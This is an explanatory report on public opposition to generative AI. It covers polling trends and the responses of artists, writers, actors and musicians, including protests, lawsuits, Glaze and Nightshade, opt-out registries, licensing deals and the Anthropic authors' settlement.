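# Public opposition to generative AI and how AI companies have tried to win acceptance

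## The opposition to generative AI and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. It reached the general public in 2022, first through image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and then, in November, through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Within weeks, groups with little else in common were objecting to it.

### Who objects, and to what

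Artists, authors, musicians and publishers object that companies trained these systems on their work without asking or paying. Workers, from screenwriters to translators, fear that employers will use AI to replace them or lower their pay. Internet users complain about "slop", careless material mass-produced with AI, and about assistants that companies add to familiar software without being asked. Parents and teachers worry about how chatbots affect children and schoolwork. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) described a wave of lawsuits that blame the technology for several deaths, including those of some teenagers.

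People who live near planned data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, object to the strain on local electricity and water. Nolan noted that most data centres may use less water than first estimated, though some have hurt local supplies. Another complaint, reported in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), is that AI will further enrich people who are already wealthy. A smaller organised movement wants to halt AI development altogether because it fears that advanced AI could end humanity.

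Opposition to generative AI has taken many forms. In December 2022 illustrators covered the portfolio site ArtStation with an image opposing AI art, and the next month three artists sued the makers of image generators. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July, both partly over AI, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In spring 2025 users of the language app Duolingo urged one another to delete it after its chief executive declared the company "AI-first". Local resistance blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects worth a combined $98 billion between April and June 2025, by Nolan's account, and Axios reported a record number of cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect an hour later outside OpenAI's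 headquarters. Two days after the attack someone fired a gun near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

### What the polls ask

Protesters are a small, self-selected group, so measuring the wider public's view requires surveys. The longest American series belongs to Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The "more concerned" share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has changed little since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The last two readings are within the margin of error of each other.

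Nearly all of the rise in concern came in the first eight months or so after ChatGPT's release. The total has been flat since then, but McClain and Park (2026) showed in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that adults under 30 grew more concerned, while the concerned share of people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The comparison with 2021 is imperfect because Pew worded that year's question differently and put a short definition of AI programs before it. The question also covers AI of every kind, and more than a third of Americans were already uneasy a year before ChatGPT was released.

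NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate a list of people and institutions that included AI, between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Of these voters, 26% felt positive about AI, 27% neutral and 46% negative. AI's net score of minus 20 was slightly worse than the minus 18 of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and several news outlets emphasized that comparison. But more voters felt negative about ICE (56%) than about AI. Much of the dislike of AI was also mild, with 22% of voters feeling very negative about it, against 47% for ICE.

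YouGov, an online polling company, found that the share of people with negative views rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June (YouGov, 2025). It was 46% at the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). On those figures, negative views increased quickly over half a year and then levelled off below one half. Axios gave a different account of the YouGov series, reporting a rise from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

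In Gallup's series with Bentley University, the share saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026). None of these series shows a steady rise in hostility since 2022.

More of the recent change has been in concern about particular harms. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports sharp rises in the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools, based on a Pew survey from October 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026)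 reports that 64% hold this view, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Few of these people seem to want AI abolished. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### How far wording changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, though the size of the gap varied widely. The table below includes four of those surveys, NBC's poll and two YouGov polls. The Ipsos figures come from a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). YouGov (2026) ran one of its two polls for The Economist in March.

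| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Negative % | Middle % | Positive % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Growing use in daily life | 52 | 37 | 9 | Pew Research Center |
| Gallup–Bentley, May | Harm against good | 39 | 52 | 9 | Gallup |
| Economist/YouGov, March | Effects on society; "equally" offered | 47 | 27 | 16 | YouGov |
| YouGov, March–April | Effects on society; "neither" offered | 46 | 17 | 31 | YouGov |
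| NBC, February–March | Feelings toward AI | 46 | 27 | 26 | NBC News |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm against good | 55 | – | 34 | Roser |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 57 | – | 42 | Political Wire |

The share of positive answers ranges from 9% to 42% across the polls, depending mostly on how easily people can avoid taking sides. The negative share varies less. YouGov, for example, ran two polls within a month of each other. One let people call the effects "somewhat positive", while the other offered only "mostly" or "entirely" positive, with "equally positive and negative" as a middle option. The positive share was 31% with the first wording and 16% with the second, while the negative share was the same. Because the polls used different samples, this is only tentative evidence that a good part of the public holds a weak opinion that leans towards AI when pressed. If companies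 can win anyone over by argument, it is presumably these people.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser left out every poll that uses an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, including YouGov's polls. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. The effect on AI polls looks small. YouGov found 46% negative toward AI in April, and NBC, which did not use an opt-in panel, found the same share a month earlier.

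### Outside the United States

Opinion elsewhere is often warmer. News reports most often quote a figure of 59%, usually credited to Stanford University, as the share of people worldwide who see more good than harm in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium, took the figure from a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. In that survey, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% agreed that such products make them nervous.

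That question is more likely to draw a favourable answer than the American ones, because it asks about products rather than society and offers a favourable statement to agree with, which tends to raise the score on any subject. The average also combines countries with very different attitudes. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore report more excitement than nervousness, while North Americans and Europeans mostly report the reverse. Opinion in Europe has still become more favourable. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

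Comparisons between countries are fairer when people in each are asked the same question. Pew asked its "concerned or excited" question in 24 other countries, and *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that concern was lower in many of them than in the United States. The newer survey behind Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) still showed the regional split. Worldwide, nearly equal numbers called themselves excited and nervous, and many were both.

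### Why use rises while liking falls

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of U.S. adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, though the question's wording changed slightly. Yet only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, while 40% expected a negative one.

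AI's users and its critics are largely different people. In June 2025, YouGov found that 32% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Of those users, 51% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one. Overall, 47% of adults expected a negative effect, but only about 9% of adults both expected one and used AI weekly, so roughly four in five critics did not use AI every week.

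But this makes the national trend harder to explain. If using AI made people like it more, approval should have risen as use spread from a third of adults to half, yet Pew's concern figure did not change. Perhaps enthusiasts came first and later users are lukewarm people who found AI handy. Or perhaps using AI does make people like it more, but news about jobs and data centres offsets the effect. Polls that question different people each time cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters a good deal to a company that gives its product away in the hope of winning people over.

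Users also have sensible reasons to be critical, since a person can save an hour a week with AI and still think it will leave the country worse off. In a Pew Research Center survey, 49% of respondents used chatbots. Of all respondents, 30% were users who said the tools help their productivity, and only 5% were users who said they hurt it. Views on jobs also differ between personal and national effects. In April 2026, 64% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to reduce the total number of American jobs, but only 36% of employed people were worried about their own job, hours or pay.

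Some people also have little choice about using AI. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, pointed out that employers require many people to use it at work, and Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. MIT Technology Review believes that people resent companies' relentless pushing of AI more than the technology itself, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Public's Love-Hate Relationship With AI* (2026). That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, so distrust of companies may explain why dislike is high, but it does less to explain any increase.

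Using AI products, approving of AI and tolerating a nearby data centre are three different things to measure. Using a product is a private decision, usually cheap and easy to reverse, and users weigh mainly their own convenience. Approval is a judgement about AI's effects on everybody, and giving it requires no sacrifice. People who live near a data centre put up with the construction and noise and may pay higher electricity bills, while the people who use the AI can live anywhere. Neighbours also have more power than survey respondents to act on their objections, because a council can refuse a permit. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, and a larger share opposed one in their own community.

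Usage records, polls and official decisions measure different things. A person can use ChatGPT every morning, tell a pollster that AI is bad for society and speak against a data centre in the evening without contradicting herself. A company that cites its user numbers as proof of public acceptance is confusing use with approval. This mistake seems to be common, since executives at several leading AI laboratories told Axios that they were surprised by the negative public opinion.

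### Persuasion, concession and inducement

Companies have answered the opposition in three broad ways. One is persuasion, which means trying to change what people believe about AI without changing material things such as their wages, bills or rights. An example is a television commercial in which a chatbot helps a farmer plan the spring planting. The approach appeals to people in the industry, who see the technology very differently from the public. In the Pew data that Stanford HAI reprinted, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of American adults. Gallup's figures are evidence against attributing this gap to public ignorance. The share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, and opinion of AI got worse in the second year.

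A concession is a change to a product or project made to meet an objection. For example, a company might add a switch that turns off the AI assistant in its word processor after users complain. The switch benefits people who still dislike AI as much as it benefits anyone else.

An inducement is money, a gift or a free service that a company offers to people whose acceptance it wants. A developer might offer a yearly cheque to every household near a planned data centre. The cheques would not reduce the building's noise or water use, but they would give the neighbours a reason to put up with it.

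Payment can be a concession as well as an inducement. For example, if a publisher complains that an AI company used its articles without paying, a contract that pays for them addresses the complaint. A free chatbot subscription for a student who fears that AI will take the job she is training for is only an inducement, because it gives her something of value without addressing her objection.

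## Visual artists and image generators: opt-outs, royalties and early access

Illustrators and concept artists, who design characters and settings for films and games, were the first people to organise against generative AI. Companies had used their pictures to build image generators that competed with them for work.

### Learning from scraped pictures

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Developers gathered these pairs by scraping, or using software to copy material from websites in bulk. Stable Diffusion, the free generator that Stability AI released in August 2022, learned from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion pictures from three billion web pages, with the short descriptions that websites attach to them. In training, the model predicts the features of a picture from its description, and software then adjusts the model to make its next prediction more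 accurate. After training, the model can produce a new picture from a description that a user types in.

Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Glaze* that people who compile collections of training images drop pictures with very short or wrong captions but keep copyrighted pictures. Captions often name the artist, so the model also learns which style goes with which name. Anyone could ask for a painting in the style of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski and get an imitation. To imitate a less famous artist, a user could train Stable Diffusion further on as few as 20 of their pictures, which took under 20 minutes on a cheap home graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away.

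"Consent, credit, compensation" became common shorthand for what artists wanted, and *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), an interview study of 20 creative professionals, uses the three words in its subtitle. Artists also feared that AI imitations could push their own pictures down the search results that customers use to find them.

Shan's team surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, and 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Of the artists who posted work online, 53% had removed some of it or expected to cut back, though many of them thought this would hurt their careers. The researchers were surprised by how much of the anger was about scraping without permission or pay, not only about AI art existing. One respondent would have had "no problem" with the generators if companies had asked artists and paid them. The team recruited through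 artists' own networks, so the sample probably overrepresented worried people. Still, if many artists shared that respondent's view, companies had room to negotiate with them in 2023.

### The ArtStation protest

In early December 2022, AI-generated pictures began to appear on the front page of ArtStation, the site where many game and film artists keep their portfolios. On Tuesday 13 December, users started posting a "No AI Art" image in their portfolios, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022). GamesRadar's *ArtStation protests intensify after Epic says it won't ban AI images* credited much of the protest to the illustrator Nicholas Kole and the costume designer Imogen Chayes. Within a week, users had uploaded the image thousands of times and it dominated the site's trending page, Artnet News (2022) reported.

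Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, owned ArtStation at the time and refused to ban AI images. On 23 December, Carter (2022) reported in *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* that the site had since begun hiding or removing the protest posts, saying they broke its terms of service.

ArtStation took almost four years and a change of owner to make a fuller concession. Epic sold the site to KitBash, a company that runs 3D art platforms, in August 2026. The new management promised in its first statement to make protection against AI training the default setting and to keep AI images from clogging the site's search pages. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, found that artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". He thought these reactions were fair, because scrapers had had more than three years to copy the site. A default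 setting also protects only against companies that choose to respect it. Some artists had already moved to Cara, a rival site that, according to Plunkett's outlet Aftermath, once grew from 100,000 to 700,000 users in five days. That growth was mainly a reaction to Meta's AI policies.

### The class action and the fair use defence

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt on behalf of artists generally. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed every claim against Midjourney and DeviantArt, but allowed the artists to try again. He also dismissed copyright claims by artists who had never registered their works. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*, only Andersen's claim that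 Stability AI had infringed her copyright by training on her work survived.

The artists amended their complaint and did much better in August 2024, when Orrick found two of their theories plausible, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal. One is that the model itself is an infringing copy because it contains their works in a transformed form. The other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing the works. Both depend on whether the works are inside the model in some form, a question he left for later. The Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) quotes him taking the same approach to a third theory, that Stability AI induced others to copy. Orrick said the answer depends on how Stable Diffusion works, so it should wait until both sides have exchanged evidence. The artists could already cite research from December 2022 showing that image generators, including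 Stable Diffusion, sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data, as VentureBeat reported.

In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed that January, eight artists claimed to represent a class numbering in the millions. The defendants, who by then included the video-AI company Runway, said they would oppose treating the case as a class action because individual issues would outweigh the common ones. The exchange of evidence has been slow. Stability AI handed over about 100 terabytes of training data without an index. The company said it kept the data that way, while the artists said they could not navigate it. The artists also had trouble finding a machine learning expert willing to testify.

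The trial was once due to start on 8 September 2026. The artists asked for more time twice that year and got it both times, first in an order described by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) and again in September. The hearing on class status and whether the case needs a trial is now set for 29 September 2027, and no trial date has been set, according to *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks such cases. The article quotes the judge as not expecting "to grant any further continuances".

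The companies' main defence is fair use, an American rule that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work, depending on factors such as how much the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt raised it against EVOX Productions, which is suing over about 104,000 of its car photographs. They also argued that their generators' pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reported that later that month Midjourney and Runway backed OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use in the lawsuits by authors and news publishers, while law professors and some AI start-ups supported the plaintiffs.

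Copyright protects particular pictures and not a way of painting, which is a serious problem for illustrators. They could win their case over the copying of their files and still have no copyright claim against a stranger who imitates their style. That may be why artists also brought claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. They argue that Midjourney took their "trade dress", a distinctive appearance by which buyers recognize whose work they are seeing, and misled people into thinking the artists endorsed it.

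### Glaze and Nightshade

In September 2022, a group of artists who did not want to wait for the courts approached computer scientists at the University of Chicago, who built a program called Glaze. Artists run it on a picture before posting it. It makes changes that people can hardly see but that shift the picture towards a different style in a model's internal representation. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong style for that artist. The University of Chicago Magazine describes a model trained on Ortiz's treated work that produced a swirl vaguely recalling Van Gogh instead of her realistic figures.

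In tests by Shan and colleagues, 93% of artists rated the protection successful, and 87% did so even when the artist had treated only a quarter of their online work. The second result matters more, since most established artists already had years of untreated pictures on the web. The developers ran these tests themselves. The protection also needs upkeep, and version 2.1 included changes to resist a new attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* page. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, counted five million downloads in the first 21 months, and the total later reached nearly seven million. The downloads show that plenty of people wanted such a tool, but not how many use it regularly.

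Glaze is defensive, while Nightshade, a tool from the same group, is closer to sabotage. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them produces wrong results for particular prompts. *Nightshade* (2023) suggested that such tools might push developers and owners to negotiate licences for training data. The idea is to make scraped pictures risky enough that paying for clean ones looks cheaper. It is unknown whether any developer has bought a licence for this reason.

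### Opt-out registries

Stability AI first responded to complaints about consent by letting artists opt out. The start-up Spawning had built Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search LAION-5B for their own pictures and opt them out of AI training. In December 2022, Stability AI agreed to exclude those pictures from the training of Stable Diffusion 3. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that Spawning would also offer opt-in requests, but pictures stayed in the training data unless their owners opted out.

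People opted images out by hand. In a test reposted by CCStartup, Ars Technica, a technology news site, searched for an advertising flyer for the Atari game *Pong* and opted out copies of it one at a time. The testers did not own the flyer, and nobody checked whether they did.

When the deadline passed on 3 March 2023, Spawning announced opt-outs for 80 million artworks and called it a significant precedent, The Decoder reported. That was about 1.6% of the pictures in LAION-5B. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), people using the website had opted out a little over 40,000 works, and the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rights holders such as the stock photography company Shutterstock. Individuals therefore accounted for roughly one opt-out in 2,000. Shutterstock had a commercial reason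 to take part, since it was selling pictures for AI training and gained nothing from a free collection that contained them.

The low individual count does not show that artists were content. To opt out, they had to hear about the site, find each copy of each picture and trust a company that many of them were angry with. *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that opt-outs shift the burdens of AI development onto the people it affects and are a poor way to govern it. Open Future was more favorable and noted that European Union law supports this kind of opt-out. But Stability AI's promise covered only its next model, not the versions already trained on the pictures, and it did not bind other developers.

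### What the contributor funds paid

Two stock image companies responded to the complaint about pay. One of them, Shutterstock, had licensed pictures to OpenAI in 2021 to train the image generator DALL-E 2. It later set up a Contributor Fund to share the income with the people who had supplied the pictures, and says it first paid out in the last quarter of 2022.

Shutterstock's fund pays contributors every six months based on how many of their pictures were in the training data. Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images* reported that contributors would also get a cut whenever Shutterstock sold a picture that its own version of DALL-E had made from their work.

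The best estimate of the fund's payments comes from Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer who asked 58 others what they had received in May 2023. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported his results. The median payment was $0.0069 per picture and the median portfolio held 2,112 pictures, which gives a payout of about $15. The averages, which a few very large portfolios pull upwards, give about $49. At the median rate, a photographer would have needed around 145,000 pictures to earn $1,000. These figures are rough because Kneschke's sample was small and covered one round of payments, but the true payments would have to be many times larger to replace a lost commission.

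He estimated the whole payout at $4.24 million, which at the median rate means around 600 million pictures. The company divided this large sum among so many pictures that contributors typically received little.

Adobe trained its image generator Firefly partly on the work of people who sell through Adobe Stock, and paid them a first bonus on 13 September 2023. The amount depended on how many approved pictures a person had ever submitted and how many licences those pictures had sold in the past year, with more weight on licences (Adobe 2023). The company called the bonus discretionary but has paid one every September since, most recently on 17 September 2026. Contributors see their own amounts on a private account page, and the published formula is not enough to work out a typical payment. Adobe now counts AI-generated pictures too, so people who upload those can also earn the bonus.

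Adobe (2024) also told contributors that customers would soon be able to adjust stock pictures with AI, which it expected to raise contributors' earnings by selling more licences. That would be worth more than a bonus if it happened. But customers can also use the same tools to generate a picture instead of licensing one, and contributors bear the risk of losing those sales.

Both funds pay artists for the use of their work, as artists had asked, but the companies set the price and paid after the training.

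### Early access to Sora

Before releasing its video generator, Sora, to the public, OpenAI gave free access to a number of visual artists, designers and filmmakers and asked for their feedback. On 26 November 2024 some of them published a working connection to Sora on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so that anyone could make videos with it. OpenAI closed the connection after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

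The group's open letter addressed OpenAI as "corporate AI overlords". In a passage reprinted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), the artists wrote that they had joined as testers and creative partners but had come to believe that OpenAI was luring them into "art washing", lending their names to the claim that Sora is useful to artists. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI's Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* reported that they called themselves unpaid research staff and "PR puppets", and that more than 600 artists signed. Many of the signatories had presumably never used Sora. The leakers said they were not against AI but objected to OpenAI's tight control over the programme and over what testers could say about it.

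OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped to shape Sora's features and safeguards, and that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. Testers only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). This is a fair answer to the charge of exploitation, since people were free to leave, but it does not address pay or the complaint that OpenAI wanted only favourable publicity. The leakers were a minority of the testers, and the rest may have been happy. But OpenAI had picked the testers itself, and the programme still led to several days of bad press about how it treats them.

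### What artists think now

The recent surveys can show whether artists' opposition has lasted, but not which offer failed, because they did not ask artists to judge a particular fund or registry.

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. By comparison, NBC found that 46% of American voters had negative feelings about AI.

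The sample exaggerates the difference. Most participants came from online communities, through invitations that spread from the contacts of the first author, who is also an illustrator. The researchers checked portfolios to keep out impostors, but they warn that a survey about AI's effects on work attracts people with strong complaints. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a small study of queer artists, had the same problem. Its recruitment notice asked for both positive and negative views, but mostly critics replied.

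*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports more division among a group of about 250 artists. Around 61% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, but 46% called AI art models a positive development for art. A larger share, 81%, wanted developers to disclose in detail which pictures they train on.

Their answers about fair compensation are a problem for the funds. Only 34% chose a flat fee or a share of revenue, and only about a quarter of all these artists preferred a share of revenue, or royalty. Another 22% wanted no money but no commercial use either, and 20% would have donated their work. Many of those who did not prefer a royalty cared about who profits, and payment from a company that sells the results does not address that concern.

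Artists' complaints are also increasingly about jobs, which payment for training data does not address. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 80% of artists believed they compete with generative AI, 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn and 54% said it had lowered their income. These figures are self-reported, and other causes may have contributed to the losses. Some artists reported gains, including an illustrator whose customers had become keener on handmade work.

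Few of these artists have taken up the new tools offered to them. A handful used Adobe's generative features by choice, and others used chatbots for side tasks such as marketing keywords. One painter and illustrator tried Midjourney during its test period but stopped after learning that the company had used art without permission. Another illustrator stopped using Adobe's software altogether because they feared the company would train AI on clients' work. A third artist had not updated Photoshop for a long time and still kept having to turn off new features.

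## Writers, publishers, actors and musicians: strikes, licences and settlements

Screenwriters, actors, authors and musicians shared many of the illustrators' complaints but had more leverage. Hollywood's unions can shut down production, so film studios had to bargain. Publishers and record labels own large catalogues of registered copyrights and can afford long lawsuits, so AI companies had to bargain too.

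### The Hollywood strikes and later contracts

Film and television writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118. Their unions were bargaining with the studios, which wanted to use AI, rather than with the companies that make it.

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) feared that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then hire a writer to fix it. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one, and may have to share the credit. Under the 2023 contract, AI output does not count as a script or source material, so a writer who starts from a chatbot's draft gets the fee and credit for original work. Studios must tell writers if any material they provide is AI-generated, and cannot require writers to use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts, and the union reserved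 the right to object.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, worried most about digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's face or voice. The 2023 contract required studios to get an actor's consent to use a replica and, when they made one during a production, to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Studios only had to notify the union and bargain with it to use "synthetic performers", AI-generated actors that do not copy any particular person. About 78% of voting members approved the contract, and many of those who opposed it thought the AI terms were too loose.

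SAG-AFTRA added AI terms to its animation contracts and then to its contracts with advertisers. The 2025 advertising contracts cover consent, pay and control over performances, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) called its strongest AI protections to date. That year, the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood caused an uproar in Hollywood. In the 2026 contract, the studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly" and to show that any synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value". The two sides did not define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Disputes can go to arbitration, and union leaders expect this to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases, RedShark News (2026) reported. But a studio might argue that a lower cost is a kind of value, and an arbitrator could agree.

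The writers' new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps the 2023 terms and adds one on training. According to a summary by the WGA (2026), studios must give the union written notice if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask for talks, including about payment, but writers did not get a veto or a guaranteed share.

Members approved both contracts easily. Among those who voted, 90.38% of writers and 91.4% of actors said yes, though only 19.3% of eligible actors voted, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. These votes are weak evidence of members' views on AI, because members had to accept or reject the whole package. The writers' package included at least $321 million in extra contributions to a health fund that was running short of money.

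### How a licensing deal works

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a rights holder for permission to use its work. The two sides have to agree on which works the company gets, whether it may only train on them or also show them in its answers, and how long the permission lasts. The fee goes to the copyright owner, who is often not the person who created the work.

News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in May 2024 that covers current and archived articles and is reportedly worth $250 million (Publishers Weekly, 2024). American employers own the copyright in what their staff write at work, so News Corp could license the articles without asking its reporters, and copyright law did not require it to share the fee with them.

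The book publisher HarperCollins also belongs to News Corp, but its authors had more say because book authors usually keep their copyright and license it to the publisher. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors a three-year deal with an unnamed AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 a book, split equally between author and publisher, and HarperCollins would include a book only if its author opted in. The AI company agreed to limit how much text its models would reproduce word for word and not to train on pirated material.

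Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, told Publishers Weekly that she appreciated the opt-in because it recognised that the right to license belongs to the author. She had doubts about the equal split but thought an author with ten titles could earn "meaningful money". Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they did not know who the buyer was. He also doubted that a three-year term meant much, since a company cannot easily remove a book's influence from a model when the licence runs out. The author Daniel Kibblesmith, whose agent had forwarded him an offer for his picture book *Santa's Husband*, called the offer "abominable".

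Recorded music has two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. Universal Music Group, the largest record company, had sued Udio, a service that generates songs from written descriptions. They settled at the end of October 2025, when Universal Music Group (2025) announced a payment from Udio, licences covering both copyrights, and a joint service to launch in 2026 with AI trained on licensed music. Neither company published the sums. Universal promised its artists and songwriters "further revenue opportunities", which is much less specific than a fixed sum such as $2,500 a book.

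After settling with Universal Music, Udio immediately stopped letting people download the songs they had made, and many users appeared to leave in protest, according to Lethbridge Herald's *Universal Music and AI song tool Udio settle lawsuit* (2025). Universal wanted Udio's output to stay inside what it called a "walled garden", presumably so that AI songs would not compete with its own artists on other streaming services.

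Suno, Udio's main rival, took a similar approach with other labels. It signed with Warner Music Group in November 2025 and later released v6, a family of models it said it had retrained from scratch. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reported that Warner, BMG and Believe will get a share of Suno's revenue and decide how to divide it among their artists. Neither Suno nor the labels had said which artists consented.

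### The Anthropic authors' settlement

The largest payment so far settled a piracy lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi, and the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but not on illegal copies, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explained.

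The authors had therefore lost on the question that mattered most to many of them, whether a company needs permission to train on a book. But they still had the piracy claim, and American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully copied. The class eventually included 482,460 books, which made the theoretical maximum about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

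Four conditions decided whether a book qualified, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026):

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two pirate collections.
- It had an ISBN or ASIN, the numbers that booksellers and Amazon use to identify books.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.
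- It was on a fixed list of works that both sides had accepted.

The Anthropic settlement's registration requirement excluded many authors, though registering a book was often the publisher's job. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) includes a complaint from a writer whose publisher registered two of her books but not three others. She got nothing for the three and had to share the money for the two. Writers whose books were excluded can still sue, but without timely registration they generally cannot claim the fixed damages that made this case worth $1.5 billion.

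The fund works out to about $3,100 for each listed book. The lawyers asked for $187.5 million and Martínez-Olguín allowed them about $101.6 million. After their fees and other costs, about $1.38 billion remained for the 440,490 books claimed by April, or $3,127 a book, according to a calculation that Writer Beware reprinted. Publishers whose contracts are still in force normally take half, which leaves the author about $1,560. HarperCollins offered authors more than that for a three-year licence they were free to refuse.

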